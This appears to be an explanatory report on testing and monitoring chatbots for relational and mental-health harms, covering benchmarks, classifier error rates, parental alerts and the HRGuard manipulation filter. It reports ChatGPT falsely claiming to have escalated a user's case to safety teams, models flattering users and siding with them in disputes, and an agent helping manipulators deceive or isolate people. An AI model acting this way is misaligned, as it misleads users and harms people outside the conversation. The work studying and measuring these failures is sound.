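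Testers could not find this effect by studying a single evening more closely. For harms that build up, the length of a study can matter far more than its size. A randomised trial with the usual statistical standards (a 5% significance level and 80% power) would need about 365,000 people in each group to detect a fall from 30% to 29.7%, but only about 80 to detect the fall from 30% to 12%.

The numbers are invented, and the assumption that the effect never fades is a strong one. A friend may call first, or the man may tire of the chatbot. The steering trial found no sign that the average user is on a path like his.

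A stricter policy of failing any reply that makes staying in sound acceptable would also fail many harmless replies. For example, "a quiet night in is fine too" is a good thing to tell someone who has been out four nights running. To apply the policy sensibly, the grader would need information about how often the user has been out lately, which the prompt doesn't contain.

### Long conversations and simulated users

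Both the person's and the model's behaviour can change over a long relationship, and developers have made good progress in testing the model. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards. Tests made of short prompts end too early to detect this failure.

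Two months later, OpenAI had a set of long test conversations, based on real-world scenarios and chosen because models were likely to fail on them. It estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable. But stored conversations have their own weakness, which is that the user's messages don't change in response to what the new model writes.

Testers address this by having a second language model play the user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes realistic but adversarial simulated users, in conversations that change depending on how the tested model replies. A grader checks every reply, whereas the standard tests check only the last one. The score is the share of replies that comply with policy. GPT-5.5 Instant scored 99.9% for mental health, 96.3% for emotional reliance and 91.3% for self-harm.

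Scoring each reply separately can make a model look safer than scoring whole conversations would. If a conversation had 20 replies and failures fell at random, a model that scored 96.3% per reply would complete only 47% of conversations without a failure. The previous model, which scored 99.5%, would complete 90%. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so more conversations than this would have none. These simulated users are also difficult on purpose.

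OpenAI described the fall from 99.5% to 96.3% as not statistically significant. But the share of failing replies rose about sevenfold, so the test evidently cannot distinguish even a change of that size from chance. OpenAI saw no increase in undesirable replies in online experiments and said it would investigate the disparities between the two kinds of test.

The method remains in use. OpenAI reports in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the model did better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in all three areas. OpenAI also tested the model on conversations about self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's intent, so the model has to infer it from the whole conversation. Some of those tests included a safeguard that combines safety signals from separate conversations. These tests are a good answer to the complaint that developers test only one reply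 at a time.

A simulated user, however, has no real relationships that a chatbot could harm. Developers can have a model play a lonely man and check whether the chatbot encourages him to call someone. This does not show whether a real man would call, because any change in the simulated man over 90 evenings comes from the model's instructions and its predictions of how he would behave. Simulations fitted to the histories of real users might forecast outcomes reasonably well, but someone would first have to collect those histories.

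### Whether a score measures the right thing

A test has construct validity if it measures what it is meant to measure. A test that scores replies for emotional reliance does not show whether anyone becomes reliant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *GPT 5.5* (2026) that OpenAI's mental health measures in effect check for policy violations rather than whether a reply helps or harms the user, which he considers most important.

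OpenAI has a partial check on this because in 2025 it also asked clinicians to rate replies in difficult conversations. The table shows their ratings beside the automated scores.

| Area | Automated pass rate, August to October 2025 versions of GPT-5 | Fall in automated failures | Fall in undesired replies as clinicians rated them, GPT-4o to the new GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and related conditions | 27% to 92% | about 90% | 39% |
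| Self-harm and suicide | 77% to 91% | about 60% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 97% | about 95% | 42% |

Both methods clearly show that the model mishandles these conversations much less often than it used to. But the clinicians found smaller gains than the automated evaluation did, especially in the two areas where the automated evaluation found the largest gains.

The two columns probably differ because the clinicians saw different conversations or applied different standards. The columns also compare the new model with different older ones, which makes them hard to compare directly, but this is a less likely explanation. OpenAI had already reported that GPT-5 handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o, so the comparison with GPT-4o should, if anything, show the larger gain.

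The clinicians also disagreed with one another, reaching the same verdict on a reply 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. Some of that agreement could be chance, and how much depends on how many replies they rejected. If two clinicians each rejected half of the replies at random, they would agree 50% of the time. If each rejected one in five at random, they would agree 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and an actual figure of 74% would be only slightly better than chance.

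A grading model rated GPT-5's replies as following OpenAI's guide 97% of the time, while experts agree on what counts as a good reply about three quarters of the time. A rise from 97% to 99% would therefore be weak evidence that the replies had become better for users. This limit is no sign of carelessness at OpenAI, since experts have not settled what a good reply to a lonely person is.

Tests can also count warmth as support. *CompanionBench (2026)*, an interactive benchmark in Chinese and English, tries to separate the two by examining, for example, whether a model challenges someone when appropriate instead of affirming them. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive and would have ranked near the top on a benchmark that rewarded immersion.

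### A benchmark for relational behaviour

Researchers outside the companies have also written standards for how a chatbot should behave with people. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested models with 368 prompts and found that replies which reinforced companionship were much more common than replies which maintained boundaries. For *EUDAIMONIA*, a newer and larger benchmark, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) drew up a code of conduct with input from more than 30 psychologists and from trust-and-safety staff at AI companies. Under the code, a chatbot should be open about not being human, protect people's relationships with each other and not prolong conversations beyond what the user needs.

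The benchmark covers nine behaviours that break this code, including flattering users, claiming to have feelings, deferring to users who are wrong, and offering the chatbot as a substitute for human company. Huang and colleagues searched WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations, for opening messages that had prompted such behaviour. They kept 322 of these and added 647 that language models had rewritten from other real messages.

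Each message has a list of behaviours it could provoke, for a total of 3,147 checks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did the grading, and replacing it with a model from OpenAI or Google hardly changed the ranking.

xAI's Grok models went from the highest violation rate among the 26 models, 67.3% of checks, to the lowest, 13.8%, in 19 months. The rate was 19.2% for GPT-6 Astra and 28.6% for Claude Opus 5.5, although both score higher than Grok 4.7 on general benchmarks. Giving a model more time to reason made no difference in the one case Huang and colleagues tried.

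The overall rate hides some persistent problems. Even Grok 4.7 failed 53.1% of the checks on disclosing that it is an AI to users who show signs of treating it as a real person. All checks also have equal weight, so a stray "we" that suggests the chatbot is human counts as much as a claim to be the only one who understands the user.

Huang and colleagues then tested 16 models on 229 conversations of two to five turns, chosen because ChatGPT's first reply had broken no rules but a later one had. Every model they tested on both opening messages and conversations broke a rule in a larger share of the conversations, partly because a conversation gives it more chances. The ranking mostly held, but Claude Opus 4.7 dropped from fifth to 11th and Opus 4.6 from sixth to 14th. A test of opening messages alone would have missed the main reason, which is that both models flattered users and imitated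 human speech far more often in the conversations.

EUDAIMONIA improves on company tests in several ways. Its standard is public and independent of any one developer, and its prompts come from real messages or closely resemble them. Huang and colleagues have withheld the longer conversations so that developers cannot train on them. The benchmark detects some of the change in a model's behaviour over a conversation, but only up to five turns.

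Huang and colleagues' test still misses slow change in a person. It leaves out the parts of their code that concern long-term use, such as limits on notifications, and they state that it measures precursors of harm, not harm itself. The evidence linking these precursors to harm comes from a few court cases and from research into what makes people like and grow attached to each other. That is a reasonable basis for caution, but a better score may not mean less attachment. In the steering trial, attachment peaked at moderate warmth, so making an extremely warm model less warm could make people more attached to it.

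### From a model's score to what people achieve with it

Even a valid test of a model leaves out what the user contributes to the result. The clearest measurement of this comes from a randomised medical study that Andrew Bean and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes it as the largest user study of language models helping the public with medical decisions.

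The Express Tribune's *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes a study in which researchers worked with doctors to write ten scenarios, from a common cold to a life-threatening bleed on the brain. Three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) identified the condition in 94.9% of cases when tested alone. Yet the 1,298 participants did no better with a chatbot than with other methods, such as an internet search. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) reports that people using the same models identified the condition in under 34.5% of cases.

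So at least 60 percentage points were lost between the model and the user. The loss could come from what people typed, how the model interpreted it, or what people understood and believed of the answer. A test prompt bypasses most of this because the testers have already described the case. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* calls the missing step the "preformulation gap" and points out that doctors close it by taking a history. In a 1975 study of 80 new outpatients, the diagnosis doctors reached from the referral letter and the history matched the final one in 66 cases.

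The models in the Oxford study are now several generations old, so its percentages may not hold for current ones. Newer models may be better at drawing information out of people. The more recent paper tests this by checking whether models ask the key questions first and correct unsafe plans, though it doesn't test patients. To the extent that the gap depends on these skills, it is a property of the model, and developers can train and test for them.

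The Oxford result is still the closest thing to a direct demonstration that no test of a model by itself can, even in principle, show how it will turn out with people. But the result comes from medicine, a neighbouring field, and the gap may not be the same size in friendships. Unlike a medical scenario, a friendship has no correct answer and doesn't take place in one sitting.

The mechanism does carry over to conversations about relationships. A man who tells a chatbot that he would rather skip an invitation may not mention that it is the fifth in a row. A static test could check whether the model asks when he last saw his friends, but not whether he answers truthfully or goes out afterwards. The Oxford Internet Institute, which co-led the medical study, concluded that standardised tests alone cannot establish whether such systems are safe for the public, and that the systems need trials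 with real users, as new medicines do.

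## What monitoring after release can and cannot detect

After releasing a product, a developer can follow how people use it for as long as they keep using it. No test before release allows this, and the largest trials lasted four weeks. Monitoring means checking this use for signs of harm and responding to them.

### From flag to response

The search starts with a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic describes the one on its Claude.ai service as a small AI model that scans active conversations for possible suicidal thoughts, including in fiction about suicide or self-harm. A classifier typically produces a score, and the developer chooses the threshold above which a score counts as a flag. The flag then triggers a response:

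- Claude.ai shows a banner that directs the user to a helpline. Nobody else learns of it.
- ChatGPT can hand the conversation to another model. OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced this for signs of acute distress. The replacement is a reasoning model, which takes longer to work through the context before it answers.
- Parents who have linked their account to a teenager's can receive an alert. The Decoder reported that the system can also alert emergency services if necessary. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) extended the parental alerts from self-harm to eating disorders.
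- Adults can nominate someone for ChatGPT to alert, under a feature that OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in May.

A trusted contact must be an adult and accept the invitation within a week. If the automated system detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways to start a conversation with them. A small team of trained reviewers then decides whether to send the alert, aiming to review the case in under an hour. The contact learns only that self-harm came up in a worrying way, and receives no transcript.

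This is a careful design for a crisis, since the user picks the contact and a person checks the classifier's output. But it covers only self-harm, and only people who signed up for it. It would miss the man who stopped seeing his friends, because he is not suicidal. By the seventh month, he may also have nobody he would want to name as a contact.

Detection also helps only if someone acts on it. The lawsuit over the 16-year-old's death in April 2025 alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but that no one stepped in.

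### How common the warning signs are

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated how many of ChatGPT's active users show warning signs in a given week:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% (a wider category that includes implicit signs) |

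Some people appear in more than one row. Even the small percentages represent many people, because ChatGPT had more than 1 billion weekly users by September 2026, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026). If the rate has not changed, 0.15% of 1 billion users is 1.5 million people. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months after the estimates, contained no new ones, so it is unclear whether the rate has changed. Anthropic's December 2025 account of its safeguards gives test scores but no estimate of prevalence, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's numbers.

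A weekly share can also understate how many people are affected over a year. If the same people show signs of attachment every week, the yearly share is still 0.15%. But if each episode lasts four weeks and different people are affected each time, the yearly share is 13 times as high, or about 2%.

The definition matters even more. Nguyen and colleagues found behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2% of the conversations they studied, about 2,000 times OpenAI's share of messages. They studied companion apps, counted whole conversations and used a broader list of behaviours, so the figures don't contradict each other, but neither can be used as a general rate of dependence on chatbots.

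### Why most flags can be wrong

Three numbers describe how well a classifier performs. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real, recall is the share of real cases that it flags, and specificity is the share of unaffected people it does not flag.

Take one million users, of whom 1,500 (0.15%) are real cases. Suppose that the classifier has 90% recall and 99% specificity. It flags 1,350 of the real cases. It also flags 1% of the other 998,500 people, which is 9,985 false alarms. So

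precision = 1,350 ÷ (1,350 + 9,985) ≈ 12%

The classifier wrongly flags only 1% of unaffected people, but there are so many of them that they make up seven out of every eight people it flags. The table also includes a more specific classifier and a strict one that flags only the clearest cases.

| | 90% recall, 99% specificity | 90% recall, 99.9% specificity | 50% recall, 99.99% specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
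| Real cases flagged | 1,350 | 1,350 | 750 |
| Real cases missed | 150 | 150 | 750 |
| False alarms | 9,985 | about 1,000 | about 100 |
| Precision | 12% | 57% | 88% |

These accuracy figures are illustrative. OpenAI gave none for its own classifiers, but it did compare the problem to testing for a rare disease. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. OpenAI said it has to tolerate some false positives to get useful recall.

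How many false alarms a developer should tolerate depends on the response. A helpline banner shown by mistake only briefly irritates the user, so a low threshold makes sense. Mistakenly messaging someone's mother is serious, so a developer will want a high threshold or a human check. But human checks are hard to scale. With a billion users, the first column of the table becomes about 10 million false alarms and the second about 1 million. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group of reviewers who could not keep up with the disturbing content.

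False alarms also distort estimates of prevalence. If a developer knows the error rates of its classifier, it can correct for them:

real share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (recall − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the classifier flags 0.15% of users and has 90% recall. If its false-alarm rate is 0.05%, the real share is about 0.11%, but if the rate is 0.1%, the real share is only about 0.06%. A difference of 0.05 percentage points in one input halves the estimate. This is why OpenAI cautioned that small differences in measurement can change its figures significantly. The estimates are good enough to show that the problem involves a great many people, but too imprecise to show small changes from year to year.

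### Why nobody knows how many cases a classifier misses

A developer can measure precision by having people read a sample of the flagged conversations. Measuring recall is harder because it also requires finding the real cases that the classifier missed, which are rare. In the first column of the table, there are 150 missed cases among almost 989,000 unflagged users, or about one in 6,600. To find 50 of them, a team would have to read the conversations of about 330,000 people. The team's judgments would also be unreliable, since clinicians agreed with each other only about three quarters of the time on the simpler question of whether a reply was acceptable.

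Developers can plant invented conversations and count how many the classifier catches. This is worth doing, but it covers only the kinds of conversation that testers thought of.

Some real cases also leave no trace in the text, and self-harm and dependence differ in this respect. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) describes how Sophie Rottenberg, 29, confided her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, parents or best friend. Cases like this are the best argument for monitoring, because the conversation contained warning signs that nobody close to her had seen. In the case of the invented man, his friends have evidence of his dependence that may not appear in his conversations with the chatbot.

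A developer might instead track hours of use, which it can measure exactly. OpenAI did so in its first report on teenage users in October 2026. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026), teenagers averaged less than 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and fewer than 2% used it for more than three hours at a stretch. The average is reassuring about typical teenagers but gives little information about the small group at most risk. Hours of use are also a weak sign of harm, as the first Character.AI survey suggested.

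In the same report, OpenAI said that teenagers paused or left within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared, according to *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 that relays a Reuters story. OpenAI presented this as a sign that its measures work. But many conversations end within any given five minutes, and without a comparison group that received no reminder, we can't tell how many of these would have ended anyway. OpenAI could easily find out by withholding the reminder from a random share of sessions.

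A classifier's recall for dependence, meaning the share of dependent users it flags, can be measured only with information from outside the chat. One way is to ask consenting users about their lives and compare their answers with the classifier's flags. The Character.AI study collected such data on a small scale, from 237 people who answered a survey and donated their chat histories.

Another way is to listen to people who write in. Anthropic has a procedure for concerns from users or third parties, and a worried friend could in principle use such a channel to report what the text leaves out, provided the channel works. Fortune (2025) recounts the case of Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness and spent about three weeks in a paranoid delusion that ChatGPT encouraged. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* relates that when Brooks realised what had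 happened and said he needed to report it, ChatGPT claimed to have escalated the conversation to OpenAI's safety teams. OpenAI confirmed to Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher who later studied the full conversation, that ChatGPT cannot do this. Brooks then contacted the company's support team and went through several automated messages before he reached a person.

### A disputed test of parental alerts

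The closest thing to a public measurement of recall comes from Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that campaigns on children's use of media. It ran more than 4,000 prompts through teenage ChatGPT accounts before and after the August 2026 launch of ChatGPT for Teens. After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer the user to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where the testers thought it should have, so its recall on these prompts was below 75%. In an earlier assessment, Common Sense Media (2026) found that Claude showed crisis resources when testers signalled self-harm, even if they then pushed back or changed the subject.

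Parental alerts did worse. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, for up to an hour, and no alert reached the parent account. Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports only two alerts in the whole test. The accounts that produced alerts already had weeks of sensitive conversations.

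OpenAI disputes the result. *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports the company's explanation: linking two accounts can take several hours, so much of the testing took place before the alerts were active. According to 凤凰网, Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough and that none of the new ones produced a timely alert. The reply is fairly convincing on that narrow point, but it leaves fewer valid tests than the headline figure implies. A parent who links accounts on the evening of a crisis would also face the delay.

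OpenAI also told Fried that its own, larger data showed hotline information appearing more often for users under 18 during the period. That does not answer the complaint about missed cases, because the information can appear more often when more teenagers are in distress or when the system raises more false alarms, even if it still misses the same share of real cases.

Basing alerts on weeks of history could make sense because it can reduce false alarms. If the first classifier in the table alerted a parent only after flags in two separate weeks, and errors in different weeks were unrelated, false alarms would fall from 9,985 to about 100, while 81% of the real cases would still trigger an alert. But the errors are related, since a teenager who writes dark fiction will set off the classifier every week. Still, waiting for a second sign is one of the few ways to raise precision without losing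 most of the real cases. The delay may be acceptable for dependence but could be fatal for a teenager who is suicidal tonight. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether it made this tradeoff deliberately.

Alerts also reach a teenager's family only if the system treats the user as a teenager. Common Sense Media's testers registered some accounts as adults and then told ChatGPT that they were 13, and none of these accounts switched to the teenage version over many days. OpenAI says that its age estimate relies on several signals and can take up to two weeks, and that some added protections apply in the meantime. Common Sense Media lists other facts that are not public, including how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take to arrive and how often the system fails to send one.

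### Signs spread over several conversations

A classifier that examines one conversation at a time will miss a pattern that runs across many. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* introduced safety summaries to address this. A specially trained model writes a short factual note when something in a conversation bears on a serious safety concern, and ChatGPT can take the note into account if it becomes relevant in a later conversation. A question that looks innocent by itself may then call for caution because of what the user said last week.

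OpenAI tested the change on difficult simulated cases. Across separate conversations, the rate of safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. Within a single long conversation, it rose by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so we can't tell how many responses were still unsafe. If the gains are relative, a 39% improvement could mean a rise from 50% to about 70%, which leaves about 30% of responses unsafe, or a rise from 70% to about 97%, which leaves about 3% unsafe.

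OpenAI also had the notes graded in more than 4,000 evaluations, where they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistake in a note can affect how ChatGPT treats someone in later conversations. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between responses with and without the notes.

Safety summaries address the complaint that technical safeguards examine only isolated moments. They would not help the man in the example, however, because they cover only self-harm and harm to others. OpenAI said that it may later explore similar methods for biology and cyber safety, but it did not mention emotional reliance. The method would also be harder to apply to emotional reliance, because a remark like "I stayed in again" becomes worrying only after it has happened 40 times, while a statement about suicide is alarming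 the first time. To detect such a pattern, the system would have to keep notes on ordinary evenings for months, and OpenAI designed the summaries to be narrow and short-lived.

### What a fall in bad replies measures

Monitoring also lets a developer check whether a new model behaves better with real users. OpenAI compared its October 2025 update to GPT-5 with the version from that August, and estimated that the update reduced undesired replies in recent traffic by 65% in difficult mental health conversations and by about 80% in those involving emotional reliance. In conversations about suicide and self-harm, undesired replies fell by an estimated 65% as OpenAI rolled out the new model together with other safeguards.

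These figures are better evidence than a pass rate on hard test prompts because they come from real conversations. One of their main weaknesses is that OpenAI gave only the relative change. A fall of 80% could be from 50% of replies to 10%, or from 5% to 1%.

A developer can also count bad replies only in conversations it has identified as sensitive. Suppose its classifier finds half of the conversations that involve emotional reliance, and bad replies fall by 80% in that half but don't change in the other. If both halves started with the same rate of bad replies, the developer would measure an 80% fall when the true fall was 40%. This could plausibly happen because both the count and the training are likely to miss conversations that OpenAI's guides don't describe.

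The figures also describe only replies. OpenAI did not report that fewer users showed signs of attachment after the update, which would be closer to the outcome that matters. It warned that later measurements may not be comparable with earlier ones, because its definitions and tools keep changing. A simple remedy would be to apply the old and new definitions to the same sample of conversations.

### The privacy cost of looking harder

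Every improvement described so far, from longer memory to more human review, requires the company to learn more about its users, and much of that information is intimate. Users seek life advice in about 15% of ChatGPT conversations, and nearly half of those conversations concern relationships and other interpersonal problems, according to an internal document that an employee gave to *The New York Times* (Faisal, 2026, *15% of ChatGPT Chats Seek Life Advice, Internal OpenAI Document Reveals*). On these figures, a system monitoring for relational harm would have to interpret roughly one conversation in 14.

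These conversations include a lot about people other than the user. The Times article follows a man who uploads transcripts of his dates to Claude for analysis. Wider monitoring would also cover what the people he dated said, and they have no account with the company, so they have no settings to change.

Low base rates increase the loss of privacy. At 12% precision, human reviewers would read the private conversations of about seven unaffected people for every person who needed help. A former reviewer in the Pulitzer Center's story felt as if she read people's diaries for a living. Users who know that strangers may read their messages might also stop confiding in the chatbot. That would hurt people who, like Rottenberg, have told no one else, and it would leave the classifier with less to detect.

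OpenAI has tried to limit these drawbacks by restricting what the safety summaries record and by keeping transcripts out of its alerts. There is a strong case for accepting the remaining drawbacks when a life may be at stake. The case is much weaker for dependence, because the harm is usually slower and less severe, and it is not obvious what the company should do with the information.

### What to do about suspected dependence

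The accepted first step for a suicidal user is to put the person in touch with human help, but there is no accepted first step for dependence. Suppose a classifier flags the man in the seventh month, probably wrongly. The company could cut him off, but Soulmate's users grieved when that companion app closed, and he might lose his only regular conversation. It could move him to a colder model, but in the steering trial some people felt worse after saying goodbye to the coldest one. It could contact a friend, but that would be a remarkable intrusion on an adult who has broken no rule and may be content with how he spends his evenings.

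When precision is this low, a response is easy to defend only if it does no harm to users flagged by mistake. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to encourage contact with other people when a user says they prefer talking to AI, and it reminds people to take breaks. Both measures are mild enough to use with everyone, and if the company did that, it would hardly need to identify which users are dependent.

Monitoring can compare versions of a product more reliably than it can identify the people harmed. Suppose that a company gives each of two versions of a model to 10 million randomly chosen users, and that one version produces 20% more real cases of dependence. With the first classifier in the table, that version would produce only 2.4% more flags (116,020 rather than 113,350), because most flags are false alarms. But chance would rarely produce a gap of even 1,000, so the company could be confident that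 the versions affected users differently. It would not have to identify the affected users or have employees read their messages. The comparison assumes that the classifier has the same error rates for both versions. It would fail if a warmer model led people to write more affectionately without making them more dependent.

The company then has to act on the result, and the obstacle to that isn't technical. After OpenAI's early 2025 study with MIT linked heavy ChatGPT use to worse outcomes, its safety researchers considered nudging people in very long sessions to take a break. They were unsure how hard to press the product team, according to the New York Times investigation of ChatGPT users who lost touch with reality (copy on the MIT Media Lab's site). The suggestion wasn't taken up until months later, after reports of how severely some users had been affected. OpenAI also tracks whether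 people come back, which its spokesperson described as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, according to the reprint in Khaleej Times.

This supports the structural version of the claim, since the warning existed and a commercial organisation was slow to use it. Some employees objected that the study was too small and not rigorously designed. Their objection had some merit, because the study found only a correlation between heavy use and loneliness. But a break reminder takes little work to add, and OpenAI had enough users to test one properly within weeks.

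## Harm to people outside the conversation and harm from the setting

Testing and monitoring both examine the conversation between a user and a model. If a man stays in every evening to talk to a model, his friends appear in that conversation only when he mentions them. Similarly, a partner appears only when a user complains about them, and a classmate only when a user uploads their photograph. A developer can learn a lot about its users this way, but very little about the other people they affect.

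### Advice about someone who is not there

People often ask chatbots about a quarrel with somebody else. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, tested how 11 models answer such questions. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong, choosing only posts where the top comment said the poster was in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases.

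Because the researchers used only posts with a verdict against the poster, the 51% figure overstates how lenient models are about disputes in general. But the Reddit readers also heard only the poster's side and still judged the poster to be at fault, so the models had enough information to disagree with the poster.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two randomised experiments. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In the second, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight rounds with GPT-4o, which was instructed to treat their actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much the sycophantic replies shifted people's answers compared with the critical replies, in points on scales that run to 7.

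| Outcome | Imagined dispute | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −0.49 |
| Trust in the model's competence | +0.47 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the model's morals | +0.61 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.61 |

The measure of willingness to repair combined three statements, about apologising, doing something to make things better and changing one's own behaviour. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), the version of the study that *Science* published in March 2026 had more than 2,400 participants and the same main findings.

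The experiments compared a model that excused people with one that condemned them and included no balanced model, so part of the gap may come from the critical model making people more apologetic. If a balanced model fell halfway between the two, flattery would account for a drop of only about a quarter of a point in willingness to repair a real conflict. The researchers measured people's intentions straight after the chat. They didn't check whether anyone later apologised or ask the other person in the quarrel anything.

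In an exploratory analysis, the sycophantic replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to consider that person's point of view, which may explain the effect. Participants did not seem to notice the slant, since they described the two models as objective about equally often.

Ordinary tests can detect this form of harm to third parties, and developers can reduce it. Stanford reports that even having a model begin its answer with "wait a minute" makes it more critical. But a model that always sided against the user would be no better, because someone whose partner mistreats them may need to hear that they did nothing wrong.

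User ratings are a poor guide here because people trusted the sycophantic model more and rated its answers higher. Ratings were also a poor guide for the GPT-4o update. Only the user can rate a chat, so if a woman decides after one that she owes her sister no apology, she can give the chatbot a thumbs-up without her sister's view being counted.

### Messages with a hidden helper

The other person may also receive messages that a model helped write. Wang and Luppi (2026), in *ChatGPT, help me draft a breakup text*, studied 131 public posts, videos and articles about people who use AI to communicate with a romantic partner. They describe a "covert triad", an exchange that looks like two people talking but includes a model that only one of them knows about. The model becomes a third party when it interprets the partner or suggests what to say and why, but not when it only corrects spelling.

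It isn't obvious that using a model to help write an apology does harm. One user knew he was sorry but couldn't say so without sounding defensive, and a clumsy apology in his own words might have gone worse. But his partner can't take the model's role into account without knowing about it. The developer has no sign of a problem either, because the transcript shows only someone getting help with a polite message.

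Only 26 of the 131 items came from recipients, and the search terms favoured cases where a partner had found out. Wang and Luppi therefore make no claim about how common hidden AI use is, and their material can't show whether relationships suffer. It does show what people argue about, especially whether a message is sincere if the feeling is real but the words are not the sender's own.

### When AI helps one person manipulate another

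Deliberate manipulation is a clearer case of harm. In its main experiment, *Agentic Relationship Harm* tested an AI agent, a model set up to carry out tasks with tools, on 110 requests. Half came from people who wanted to deceive, isolate or exploit someone, and half came from people who suspected someone was doing this to them. The agent gave harmful help with 69% of the manipulators' requests. Adding a general instruction to behave safely reduced this only to 60%.

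The agent ran on a small open model, so these rates don't apply to the leading commercial products. The experiment points to a more general problem, which is that a manipulator and a target may both ask about secrecy or emotional pressure but need opposite answers. Refusing the whole subject leaves the target without help, and discussing it freely may help the manipulator.

The same team built a filter for this problem, which Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *HRGuard*, tested on 1,000 invented conversations of five user messages each. At each step, a language model checks the conversation for warning signs. HRGuard gives every sign a weight and adds the weights up. Help with a false identity or with financial exploitation scores 5, and help with isolating someone scores 3. Protective advice and refusals lower the score. The filter also keeps a running total:

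new total = 0.85 × old total + score for this step

The total can't fall below zero. HRGuard stops the conversation if a single step scores 5 or more, if the total reaches 6, or if it finds one of certain especially serious signs or combinations. Suppose three consecutive steps each score 3 and none contains an especially serious sign. The total goes from 3 to 5.55 and then to about 7.7, so HRGuard stops the conversation at the third step, even though no single step scored high enough to trigger it.

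HRGuard can check the user's requests before the model answers, check the model's replies afterwards, or do both. The table gives averages across eight models, and GPT-4o-mini judged the results.

| Defence | Manipulators who got harmful help | Targets who got protective help |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.9% | 86.3% |
| General safety instruction | 52.9% | 92.9% |
| HRGuard on requests | 13.0% | 85.8% |
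| HRGuard on replies | 10.1% | 85.9% |
| HRGuard on both | 0.0% | 86.1% |

Used alone, each check worked well on seven of the eight models, but the request check barely helped with one model and the reply check did nothing for another. The averages don't show these failures. Using both checks together made up for them. The team also tried three general-purpose safety filters on four of the models, and these left much more of the harmful help in place.

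The zero in the last row depends on the judge. Tan and colleagues also had other language models judge the finished conversations. Before filtering, the share with harmful help ranged from 9% to 41% across three of the four judges, counting manipulators and targets together. By all three judges' ratings, the reply check reduced that share sharply. The fourth judge, a small model, often flagged more harm in the filtered conversations, apparently because it misclassified refusals as harmful help.

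Human raters don't agree very well either. In *Agentic Relationship Harm*, three raters reached a reliability score of only 0.49 on whether a reply gave harmful help, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They scored 0.90 on whether the agent had refused, which is much easier to judge than whether its advice would help someone control a partner.

### What a filter can know about the absent person

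In the main test, Tan and colleagues gave HRGuard labels showing which users were manipulators and which were targets, and let the targets' conversations skip the filter. A real service doesn't have these labels, and when the researchers removed them in tests with two models, HRGuard caught manipulators just as well but also blocked 7.6% of the targets' conversations with one model and 5.2% with the other.

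How much these errors matter depends on what share of the people asking are manipulators. In the benchmark, manipulators and targets are equally common. If 990 of every 1,000 people who raise such subjects were instead worried about their own treatment and 10 were manipulators, HRGuard would turn away between 51 and 75 people who needed help in order to stop the 10 manipulators. The benchmark also contains no ordinary relationship advice, so the number of harmless conversations the filter would interrupt is unknown.

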